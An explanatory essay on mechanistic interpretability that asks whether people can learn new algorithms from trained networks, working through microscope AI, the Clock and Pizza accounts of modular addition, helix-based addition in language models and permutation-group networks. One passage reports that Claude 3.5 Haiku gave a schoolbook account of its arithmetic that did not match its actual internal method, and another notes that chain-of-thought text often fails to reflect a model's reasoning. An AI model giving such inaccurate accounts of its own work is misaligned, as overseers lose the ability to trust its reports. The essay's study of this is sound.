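# Learning new algorithms and concepts by reverse-engineering trained neural networks

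## What would it mean to learn an algorithm from a trained network?

A neural network is a computer program that does arithmetic on its input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers write the arithmetic, and training sets the weights. The weights start out random, so the output is noise. A training program then feeds in an example and measures the loss, which is how far the output is from the desired one. It works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After millions of such steps, the network may translate text, predict the shapes of proteins or play chess, though nobody has written down a method for doing so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of AI models, notes that people specify how models learn but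 not what they learn.

A trained network's weights hold a procedure that no person wrote and that, usually, no person has read. Reverse-engineering means working out from the weights what that procedure is. Researchers in this field, called mechanistic interpretability, mostly do it for safety. They want to audit a model for dangerous knowledge, goals or faults before anyone relies on it. But people might also want to learn the procedure for their own use. Whether anyone has yet learned a new algorithm or concept this way is a factual question, but answering it requires a careful definition of what counts.

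### What is inside a network

A network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $x$, forms weighted sums of them, and passes the sums through a simple function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are weights, which are fixed once training ends. The entries of $h$ are activations, one per neuron, and they change with every input.

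Suppose someone trains a tiny network to output the larger of two numbers $x$ and $y$, and the trained network has three neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$. The output adds the first two and subtracts the third. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-y) = y$, the network computes $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$. Reading the network's nine weights has therefore given us an algorithm for finding the larger number, which is to start with $y$ and add $x-y$ if $x$ is larger.

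Another training run might have ended with four neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-y)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)$, and an output equal to half of $(x+y) + |x-y|$. This is the midpoint of the two numbers plus half the gap between them. The two networks give the same output for every pair of numbers but compute it differently. The same ambiguity matters in large models. Barez and colleagues point out that, of two models with identical behaviour, one may rely on robust features of the input and the other on a brittle shortcut.

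In real networks, a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that activates for images of both cats and cars. Researchers therefore often study directions in the activations, which are fixed patterns across many neurons. A direction that represents one piece of knowledge is called a concept vector. Barez and colleagues deliberately define concepts to include those with no natural human description, which are the ones an outsider would most want to learn. They think the field has underexplored these concepts.

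Most language models are transformers, a design that adds attention heads to the ordinary layers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of activations for each position in the text. At each position, an attention head scores the other positions it can draw on by how well they match the current one, and copies in an average of their information weighted by those scores. This moves information between positions, whereas the ordinary layers process each position separately.

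A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable step of a computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should continue with C. A head in the first layer stores, at each position, the token just before it. At the final B, a head in the second layer gives most weight to the position that stores B as its previous token. The token at that position is C, which the head copies towards the output.

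### Recovering the procedure

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) divides reverse-engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. Most of the field's tools are for the second or third step.

Probing is the method that takes the least work. A researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. A probe could tell whether $x$ exceeds $y$ in both of the toy networks above, so probing would not distinguish the two algorithms. More generally, a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A worse problem for anyone hoping to learn something new is that somebody has to label the data for the probe, so on its own it can find only concepts that people were already looking for,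 as Sharkey and colleagues note.

Ablation goes further by setting a component's activation to zero, or to some other fixed value, and observing the effect on the output. The two toy networks normally give identical outputs, but if the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$ is removed from both and the inputs are 5 and 3, the three-neuron network outputs 3 and the four-neuron network outputs 4. Patching is a gentler variant that replaces an activation with the one the network computed on a different input. If a researcher copies activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those activations carry the information that distinguishes the two countries.

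The most direct method is to read the weights, as with the toy networks. Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, has argued more than most that this can work on real models. In March 2020, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, whose central claim is that neural network weights contain meaningful algorithms that people can find. Olah's slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* compare the task to reading code in which every variable has a question mark for its definition. The weights connect neurons, so they make sense only to someone who already knows what the neurons represent.

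### Checking the result

Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers in their field have often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. One common way to form a hypothesis is to collect the inputs that activate a component most strongly and look for what they share. When Bolukbasi and colleagues had people do this for directions in BERT, an early language model, the annotators found very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. People also tend to project their own ideas onto what they see. This can lead them to see novelty that isn't there, or to miss a new concept because they give it the nearest familiar name.

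Fidelity is the degree to which an extracted description reproduces what the network computes. To measure it for a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour remains, then ablate the circuit and see how much of the behaviour is lost. A circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues, and work by Miller and colleagues suggests that a circuit can match the full network well on average over a dataset but poorly on individual inputs. With a gap of that size, it is hard to know whether researchers have found the whole algorithm or only the part that is easiest to interpret.

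A good description should also predict what the network does on inputs that were not used to find it. Barez and colleagues propose a version of this test that measures how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour on new inputs when they have the explanation, minus how often they do so without it. A persuasive explanation can score zero on this test, and they complain that current practice rewards persuasiveness.

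The most demanding check is to rebuild the algorithm by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the weights of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, to work out how it detects curves, then reconstructed the method in an artificial network of their own. This check also matters most for learning, because someone who can write the weights without copying them knows the algorithm in a sense that someone with a well-tested diagram may not.

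### Olah's hope and microscope AI

Olah wanted this work to teach people new things as well as check that networks are safe. In a 2021 podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said it would be wonderful if people could learn "so many amazing things" from networks, though he said he had so far learned mostly "silly things, like how to classify dogs". The idea appealed to him partly because he wanted to avoid a future in which people live happily among safe machines but understand nothing about the world those machines run.

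The proposal that goes with this hope is microscope AI, a name Nick Cammarata coined. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) gives an early account. Hubinger wrote it after much discussion with Olah but warned that it was an interpretation. Developers train a model to predict some body of data, then use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned about the data. They use the findings to inform whatever they want to do, but never deploy the model as an agent, a system that itself takes actions in the world. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns what agents might do, so using a model only for inspection would avoid a good part of that worry.

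Hubinger uses Google Translate to explain the difference between using a model as a tool and as a microscope. As a tool, it is valuable for its output. As a microscope, it would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the weights, and its user might never request a translation. This idea rests on a claim in an older essay by Olah that understanding a model must involve understanding the data it works on. Olah compares this to using a telescope, which teaches one something about the instrument but, more remarkably, about the stars.

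Olah advocated microscope AI, but when he gave Hubinger four ways interpretability might help with safety, he ranked it the least important. He also agreed that agents would probably outcompete it.

The knowledge in a network may also not come in a form that people can understand. The field's guiding belief, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), is that a human-understandable description of the mechanism exists and that careful work can uncover it. Olah pictured something like a compiler run backwards, which would turn a network into readable code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. Even if every line of that code were faithful to the network, readers might not learn any idea from it. Olah also expected the concepts in models beyond human level to become alien to people.

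Sharkey and colleagues give the main argument for looking anyway. If an AI system outperforms every human-designed tool in some scientific field, that suggests it represents something about the world that people do not yet know. This seems like a good reason to examine the system, but we can't infer much from it about what we will find. The network could outperform the other tools by adding up thousands of weak, trivial cues. The same review mentions a language model one-hundredth the size of GPT-3 that predicts the next word of a text better than humans do, and it is far from obvious that this model contains any compact, undiscovered principle of English.

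In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that existing methods already allowed versions of microscope AI, but only for the few scientists who know machine learning, interpretability and the subject being studied. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still wrote of "prospects for genuine discovery".

### Three routes from an AI system to a person

People can learn from an AI system's written output, its observable behaviour, or its internals. People often don't distinguish between these sources when they discuss AI discoveries.

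Written output covers answers, proofs, programs and explanations, as well as the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model produces before its answer. Reading the chain of thought makes no direct use of the model's internals, and Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which the text did not fully reflect how the model reached its decision. Learning from behaviour means watching what a system does and inferring a rule, as when a chess player studies a program's games or a scientist varies one input and records how the prediction changes. Only work on the internals, the weights and activations, is reverse-engineering.

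The distinction determines who or what deserves the credit. If a player picks up an idea from a program's published games, interpretability research contributed nothing, however novel the idea. If an AI system writes out a new algorithm as code, nobody had to look inside the system. Credit is harder to assign when researchers use a concept vector to select examples for people to study, because the learners see only behaviour but the selection depended on internals. A fair test of such a study would compare the learners with others who saw examples chosen without the concept vector.

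### Three grades of novelty

A method or concept read from a network's internals may not be new. It is a rediscovery if it was already in the human literature, as both toy formulas for the larger of two numbers were. It is a new combination if its parts are familiar but no earlier work combines or uses them in the same way. It is new to humans if a search of earlier work finds no equivalent.

Rediscoveries are useful because researchers can check whether their tools find an answer that is already known. A claim to have learned something new needs three pieces of evidence, but only a search of earlier work distinguishes between the grades. Researchers have to search the fields where the method might already exist, possibly under another name, and recognise equivalent methods that look different on the page. One old paper can establish a rediscovery, but no search can prove that something is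 new to humans, so that grade always remains provisional. Novelty is harder to establish for concepts than for algorithms, because experts may know things they have never written down.

The description must also be faithful to what the network computes. Otherwise, the researcher may have invented an algorithm, possibly a good one, rather than learned it from the network.

Finally, a person or an ordinary program must be able to use the result without the network. For an algorithm, that means someone writes it as normal code and the code works. For a concept, it means that people who study it do better on problems they have not seen. Researchers can locate a concept vector and confirm by intervention that it affects the output, but if no one can say what it means, they have not learned the concept.

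Researchers' surprise at a network's method doesn't show that the method is new, because they may only be surprised that a network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier-transform strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. Fourier analysis is about two centuries old. Surprise also depends on what the researchers have read. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) recounts how specialists in natural language processing criticised the newer mechanistic researchers for "rediscovering" interpretability methods that the specialists had already adopted and refined. Researchers who overlook earlier work on their own tools could also overlook it in other fields, such as numerical analysis or chess.

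## How do small networks compute modular addition?

The transformer that learned modular addition using a Fourier method has become the standard example of a reverse-engineered network. It is tiny, and its task has so few possible inputs that researchers can check them all.

Modular addition means adding two numbers and taking the remainder on division by a fixed number p, the modulus. For example, if p = 7, then 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. The transformer uses a different method from a person, who would add the numbers and subtract 7 if the total was 7 or more.

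Researchers first took an interest in these networks because of the odd way they learn. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on such tasks soon got every training example right but kept failing on unseen examples, as a network that had memorised its data would. Much later in training, accuracy on the unseen examples rose sharply. They called this delayed improvement grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

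In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on addition modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. The network memorised those pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, but its accuracy on the rest approached 100 per cent only after around 10,000 passes. Nanda then used the weights to work out how the trained network did the addition.

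### The algorithm

Picture the numbers from 0 to p − 1 spaced evenly around a circle. To add b to a, start at a's position and turn through b's angle. Going past the starting point takes care of the remainder automatically, because the position after a full turn is the same as before it. The network uses several of these circles at once. On circle k, each step from one number to the next is a turn of

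$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

so k is the number of full turns it takes to count from 0 to p.

The transformer begins by looking up the cosine and sine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. It needs no trigonometry for this, because its weights hold a separate list of numbers for each input token. The attention heads and neurons then multiply these values together to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using the angle-addition identities. With $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, these are:

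$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. When p is prime, as here, that happens only if a + b − c is a multiple of p, which is true only of the correct answer. The output weights can compute the score because each term, $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, expands into $\cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$. For any given c, this is a weighted sum of two values that the network has already computed.

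Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. On circle 1, a step is about 51.4 degrees, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The identities give a combined cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and a combined sine of 0.97. That is the point at 102.9 degrees, where 2 sits. Doing the same on circles 2 and 3 and scoring every answer gives:

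| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Circle 1 alone would be enough to give the right answer, but the wrong answers 1 and 3 score fairly close behind, at 0.62. On the other circles, different wrong answers come second. Every wrong answer gets the same three values in some order, so each totals −0.5.

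A single circle works much less well when p = 113. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, with k = 14, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998 and the correct one scores 1, so a small error in the computation could make the wrong answer score higher. At k = 35, however, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. A complete set like the one in the table would take 56 circles, but this network uses only five, at k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer off by eight scores about 1.4.

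### How well the description fits

Nanda and colleagues found the first clue in the network's weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies, to the table that the network uses to look up its inputs. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial strength, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The weights that turn neuron activations into output scores were almost exactly a combination of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55 per cent of the size of the original weights.

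The activations are consistent with this. The cosines and sines of $w_k(a+b)$ explain 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activations along the ten directions that the output weights use. The scoring formula explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's final scores.

Ablation gives the strongest evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores significantly raised the loss. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of what the network computed was slightly harmful. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

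The least satisfying part of the account is how the network multiplies, since weighted sums and ReLUs do not directly multiply two inputs. Attention does some of the multiplication. A head multiplies its attention weights by the information it copies, and in two of the four heads both factors are waves of the same frequency, so their product contains the terms needed for the identities. Nanda and colleagues showed that 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing the real activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. The formulas describe what the neurons output, but they were fitted to that output and do not explain how the ReLUs produce it.

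The network's rotation is also less exact than the formulas. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, varied the inputs of the public copy of the model continuously, including to values that don't correspond to any whole number. If the network multiplied exactly, a tiny circle of inputs would come out as a circle. Instead it came out as an ellipse, typically 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as it was wide, and for k = 42 it was mirror-reversed at about a fifth of the points sampled. The model still gets all 12,769 sums right. It never receives the in-between inputs in normal use, so the distortion hardly counts against the algorithm, but it does show that the exact formulas are an idealisation.

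Other networks have learned the same method. In four more training runs, each from a different random start, the original transformer used three or four frequencies, different ones each time. Other researchers later named the method the Clock algorithm, to distinguish it from another algorithm they had found in some small transformers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found the identities in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by gradually removing noise. They used 23 handwritten letters to stand for the numbers 0 to 22 and trained the model to draw the letter for the sum of two given letters. This model grokked too. Its attention layer contained single waves at four frequencies, and the next layer contained their products. However, the researchers used the 2023 algorithm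 to decide what to look for, so they might have been less likely to notice a different one.

### Why training finds it

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they used saved copies of the network to measure how much it relied on them at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes, it didn't rely on them. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing the five frequencies hurt its performance on the training data more and more, although the intact network's accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. The network was building the algorithm while it still had the memorised answers. The memorised answers faded between passes 9,400 and 14,000, and test accuracy didn't jump until then.

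The network changed mostly gradually, even though its test accuracy rose suddenly. Weight decay drives this change. It is a training rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which favours solutions that work with small weights, and the Fourier solution needs smaller weights than a long list of memorised answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network did not grok. The amount of training data also mattered. With 60 per cent or more of the pairs, the network generalised straight away, and with 20 per cent or less it had not generalised after 40,000 passes.

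This doesn't explain why training should arrive at waves in the first place. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tackled that question in a simpler network with no attention. They ran their main experiments with ReLU neurons but built most of their theory on neurons that square their input, which makes the multiplication much easier to follow. Suppose a neuron's input weights form a wave of frequency w, shifted by an angle φ, so that it receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ). Squaring this sum produces, among other things, the term

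$$2\cos(wa+\varphi)\cos(wb+\varphi) = \cos(w(a+b)+2\varphi) + \cos(w(a-b))$$

The first term on the right is the wave in a + b that the network needs, with its shift doubled. In the trained networks, each neuron's output weights also form a wave with twice the shift of its input weights, which lets the network pick out this term. Most of the unwanted terms depend on φ and cancel when the network adds up the contributions of many neurons with evenly spread shifts.

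However, squaring also produces cos²(wa + φ) and cos²(wb + φ). These unwanted terms remain and create false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b, half as high as the true one. In the example with p = 7, the false peaks fall on 3 and 1. The correct answer still scores highest, at 1.25 after rescaling, while those two score 0.375 and the rest score −0.5. Because of the false peaks, He and colleagues call what the network computes a flawed indicator of the correct answer.

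The waves develop from each neuron's random starting weights, which are a mixture of every frequency. He and colleagues proved that a frequency grows exponentially faster than the others in its neuron, and comes to dominate, if it starts out strong and its input and output shifts happen to be close to the doubled relationship. This would explain why different runs of the transformer ended up with different frequencies. It is less clear why the transformer uses so few, since all 11 possible frequencies remained in the simpler network, with p = 23 and 512 neurons.

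### Was any of it new?

Almost every part of the algorithm was already known. The angle-addition identities go back to ancient astronomy, and textbooks describe modular addition as rotation. The scoring rule is also familiar, because when k runs over all the frequencies, the sum of cosines is a standard number theory test for whether two numbers leave the same remainder. This is why the table for p = 7 is so neat.

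This is a strange way to add, because a person who can work out a + b − c has already added a and b. It makes sense only for a machine that can easily look up wave values and take weighted sums but has no built-in instruction for "subtract 7 if the total is 7 or more". Using a few frequencies instead of the full set also suits such a machine, because it requires fewer weights and still leaves a wide enough gap between the best answer and the runner-up.

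So this was at most a new combination of old identities into a circuit for addition. Even that judgment is provisional, because Nanda and colleagues do not report searching number theory or signal processing for the same procedure. The earlier work they reviewed was on grokking, sudden changes in training, and circuits. They claimed to have fully reverse-engineered the network and to have used the result to explain how grokking happens, but they did not claim any new mathematics.

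In a later comment on Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), the blog post that preceded the paper, Nanda wrote that the main achievement was to prove that people could recover "non-trivial and unexpected algorithms" from a trained network at all. He found the particular algorithm "much less interesting" and thought other people were too interested in it. He also warned that his techniques were too specific to modular addition to be very useful on real models, though he hoped they would prove relevant to how language models add.

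The algorithm passes the test of being usable without the network, since a programmer could write it in a few lines. But there would be no reason to, because it computes hundreds of cosines to get a result that normally takes one addition and sometimes a subtraction.

### Do language models add this way?

Nanda's hope was at least partly justified. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models had learned ordinary addition, with no modulus, from general text. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent.

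All three models represent a number by its position along a straight line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a generalised helix, because a helix is a circle stretched out along a line. Three of the circles track familiar properties of a number. The circle of period 2 separates odd from even, the circle of period 10 holds the last digit and the circle of period 100 holds the last two. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal notation is also a helix in this sense.

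In GPT-J, the model they examined most closely, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the final position in the text. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. To test the representation, they gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in a nine-quantity helix for the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the full activations, so the helix carries most of the information the model uses for addition. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where a generic nine-quantity summary of the activations worked better.

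Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that layers 14 to 18 carry out the multiplication in the angle-addition identities, but they could not isolate that computation, and they note that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it in the tiny transformer either. Their evidence for the Clock algorithm is therefore mostly about the inputs and outputs of this crucial step, which some other procedure could share.

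Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that computes the last digit exactly. Together they give 95. This fits the helix reasonably well, since the line could supply the rough size and the circle of period 10 could supply the last digit. However, Anthropic does not describe its findings in those terms, and it cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

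When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which revealed nothing about the method it had actually used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

It is also possible that language models have no single algorithm for addition. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that specific neurons implement a collection of heuristics instead. This disagreement may be partly about words. A neuron that follows a wave of period 10 in a + b will be most active when the sum ends in certain digits, and one could reasonably call that a heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that a model may use the Clock algorithm together with other methods.

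None of these studies has produced a method of addition that people should adopt. They were unlikely to, because the method taught in schools is already exact and very short. People who do sums in their heads already estimate the size of the answer and check the last digit separately. The helix may well help a language model, because the model's internal representation of size is too noisy to give exact answers by itself, but GPT-J still gets about one sum in five wrong.

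## Can two explanations of the same arithmetic network both be right?

Researchers disagree about how language models do arithmetic, and they also disagree about how tiny networks do it, even though they can run a tiny network on every possible input. For two tasks, modular addition and the rearrangement of objects, research teams have published different algorithms for identical or nearly identical networks.

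### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of small transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like the network Nanda and colleagues had studied. The other had attention fixed to always mix the two inputs equally. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles and learned to add correctly. The first seemed to use the Clock algorithm, which multiplies cosines and sines. But fixed attention can't multiply one input by another, so the second kind needed a different method, which the researchers called Pizza.

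The Pizza algorithm is easiest to see on a 12-hour clock face. It treats the two numbers as points on the rim and uses the point halfway between them. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2. The midpoint of 0 and 4 does too, but it is closer to the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. All three pairs sum to 4 modulo 12, and every other pair with that sum also has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

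In symbols, the midpoint on circle k is

$$\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Averaging has halved the angle for a + b, and the network has to double it again. It can do this with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLUs are enough to compute an absolute value. The score for each answer c is then approximately

$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

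This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. The factor is zero when a and b are exactly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their different sums. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network therefore needs several circles, so that pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are farther from opposite on another.

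Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. When they left the fixed-attention network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed at particular distances between a and b. With three circles, it reached 91.4 per cent and the ordinary network reached 100 per cent. For a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. They also compared how the scores respond to small changes in each input's position. In Pizza, only the sum of the two positions matters, so the responses to the two inputs should match. The similarity between these responses was 99 per cent in the fixed-attention network and 33 per cent in the ordinary one.

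Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention strengths between the two extremes. Weak attention produced Pizza and strong attention produced Clock, with a fairly sharp switch between them, though some networks may combine the two. This result covers only the networks that arranged their numbers in clean circles, about a third of the one-layer transformers. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and they left the algorithms of those networks for later work.

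### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. When the modulus is a product of numbers that share no factors, the original theorem lets you solve a smaller problem for each number and combine the results.

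We can work out 4 + 5 modulo 6 using the factors 2 and 3. An even number plus an odd number is odd, so the answer must be 1, 3 or 5. The remainders of 4 and 5 after division by 3 are 1 and 2, which add up to a multiple of 3, so the answer must also be 0 or 3. Only 3 is in both sets. Evenly spaced sets like these are called cosets.

A neuron whose input weights form a wave can pick out a coset. If the modulus is 66, a wave with 11 full cycles repeats exactly every 6 numbers, so it peaks at 0, 6, 12 and so on. If the modulus is 67, which is prime, the problem can't be split into smaller ones. A wave with 11 cycles then repeats about every 6.09 numbers. Its value is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6, 0.98 at 12 and 0.93 at 24, so the neuron still responds almost equally to these numbers. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different approximate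 coset, and the correct answer is the number that fits all of them best. The network finds it by adding up scores, whereas the exact theorem identifies the one number that belongs to every set.

McCracken and colleagues originally expected networks to learn the exact theorem whenever the modulus allowed it. With a modulus of 66, the networks were more likely to learn frequencies that give exact cosets. But they often learned only one of these, along with other frequencies that did not divide the modulus, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved in much the same way.

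The approximate version helps explain why a network can work with so few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, eight random frequencies are enough for addition modulo 113 to give a 90 per cent chance that the correct answer outscores every other by at least a fifth of the maximum score. For a modulus of one million, 18 are enough. The trained networks showed roughly this logarithmic growth if they had a trainable lookup table for their inputs or more than one hidden layer. Networks that had neither feature learned every possible frequency, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

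It is less clear how much the account explains about the addition itself. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any wave-shaped neuron satisfies their definition, so the approximate theorem follows almost automatically once we know that the neurons are waves. The account unifies Clock and Pizza by leaving out the step where they differ, which can be reasonable. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of links, which is the same algorithm whether the programmer stores the pending items in a linked list or a queue. In this sense, Clock, Pizza and the approximate theorem could all be correct.

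However, several of the same researchers have since challenged the Clock account on factual grounds. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the values entering the ReLUs of the original Clock and Pizza networks. If the Clock network had added the angles by this stage, those values should have traced a circle. Instead, they filled a disc, as in the Pizza network, and two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of their variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the researchers concluded that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

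This is good evidence against attention doing most of the multiplication in these networks. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm throughout, because they could begin with the same disc and process it differently. The original networks responded very differently to changes in their inputs.

### Networks that multiply permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the same set. The rule must give the same result however you bracket a longer combination. One element must leave the others unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that undoes it. The 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects form a group called $S_5$. Combining two permutations means doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

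In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine permutations and explained the results with representations. A representation assigns each element of a group a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. In modular addition the matrices can be rotations, which is where the cosines and sines come from. The simplest useful representation of $S_5$ assigns 1 to permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The "standard" representation assigns each permutation a different four-by-four matrix.

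In their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them to get the matrix for the combined permutation, ab. For each possible answer c, it multiplies the matrix for ab by the matrix for the inverse of c and adds up the diagonal entries to get the trace. If c is correct, the two permutations cancel out and the trace is at its maximum.

The evidence looked strong in the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, where the traces for two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. Replacing the real scores with those traces cut the loss by 70 per cent. They could also recover the matrix for ab from the activations, and removing the standard matrix's contribution raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55. But they treated the ReLUs' multiplication of four-by-four matrices largely as a black box.

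Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. In a permutation group, one coset is the set of all permutations that move object 1 to position 5. Suppose a neuron must detect whether a combined permutation belongs to this set. The first permutation moves object 1 to some middle position, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. The second permutation moves the contents of some position to position 5, and the neuron receives the negative of the value for that position. If the two positions match, object 1 ends up in position 5 and the two inputs sum to zero.

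For instance, if the first permutation puts object 1 in position 2, the neuron receives 2. If the second then moves the contents of position 4 to position 5, the neuron receives another 2. The total is 4, so the neuron is active, and object 1 can't have ended up in position 5. The ReLU turns negative totals into zero, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can detect them. With neurons for all 25 pairs of object and position, the network can identify the resulting permutation without multiplying any matrices.

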